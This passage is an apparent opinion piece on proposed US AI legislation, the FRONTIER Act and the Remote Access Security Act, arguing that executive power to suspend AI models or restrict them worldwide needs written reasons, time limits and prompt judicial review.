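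People who distrust presidents with any new power over AI can cite what officials did in 2026 under much weaker laws. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, suspend a model for 45 days even if the department's own AI security chief disagreed. The threat of a suspension could be enough to make a company change its politics.

Presidents already restrict models through export letters and requests that companies are afraid to refuse. The FRONTIER Act would at least require written reasons, an end date and notice to Congress within three days. That would improve on the present system, but Congress should also let a judge review a provisional order within days. The Remote Access Security Act needs this safeguard even more, because it would give the Commerce Department worldwide power over American models with no time limit and very little court review.
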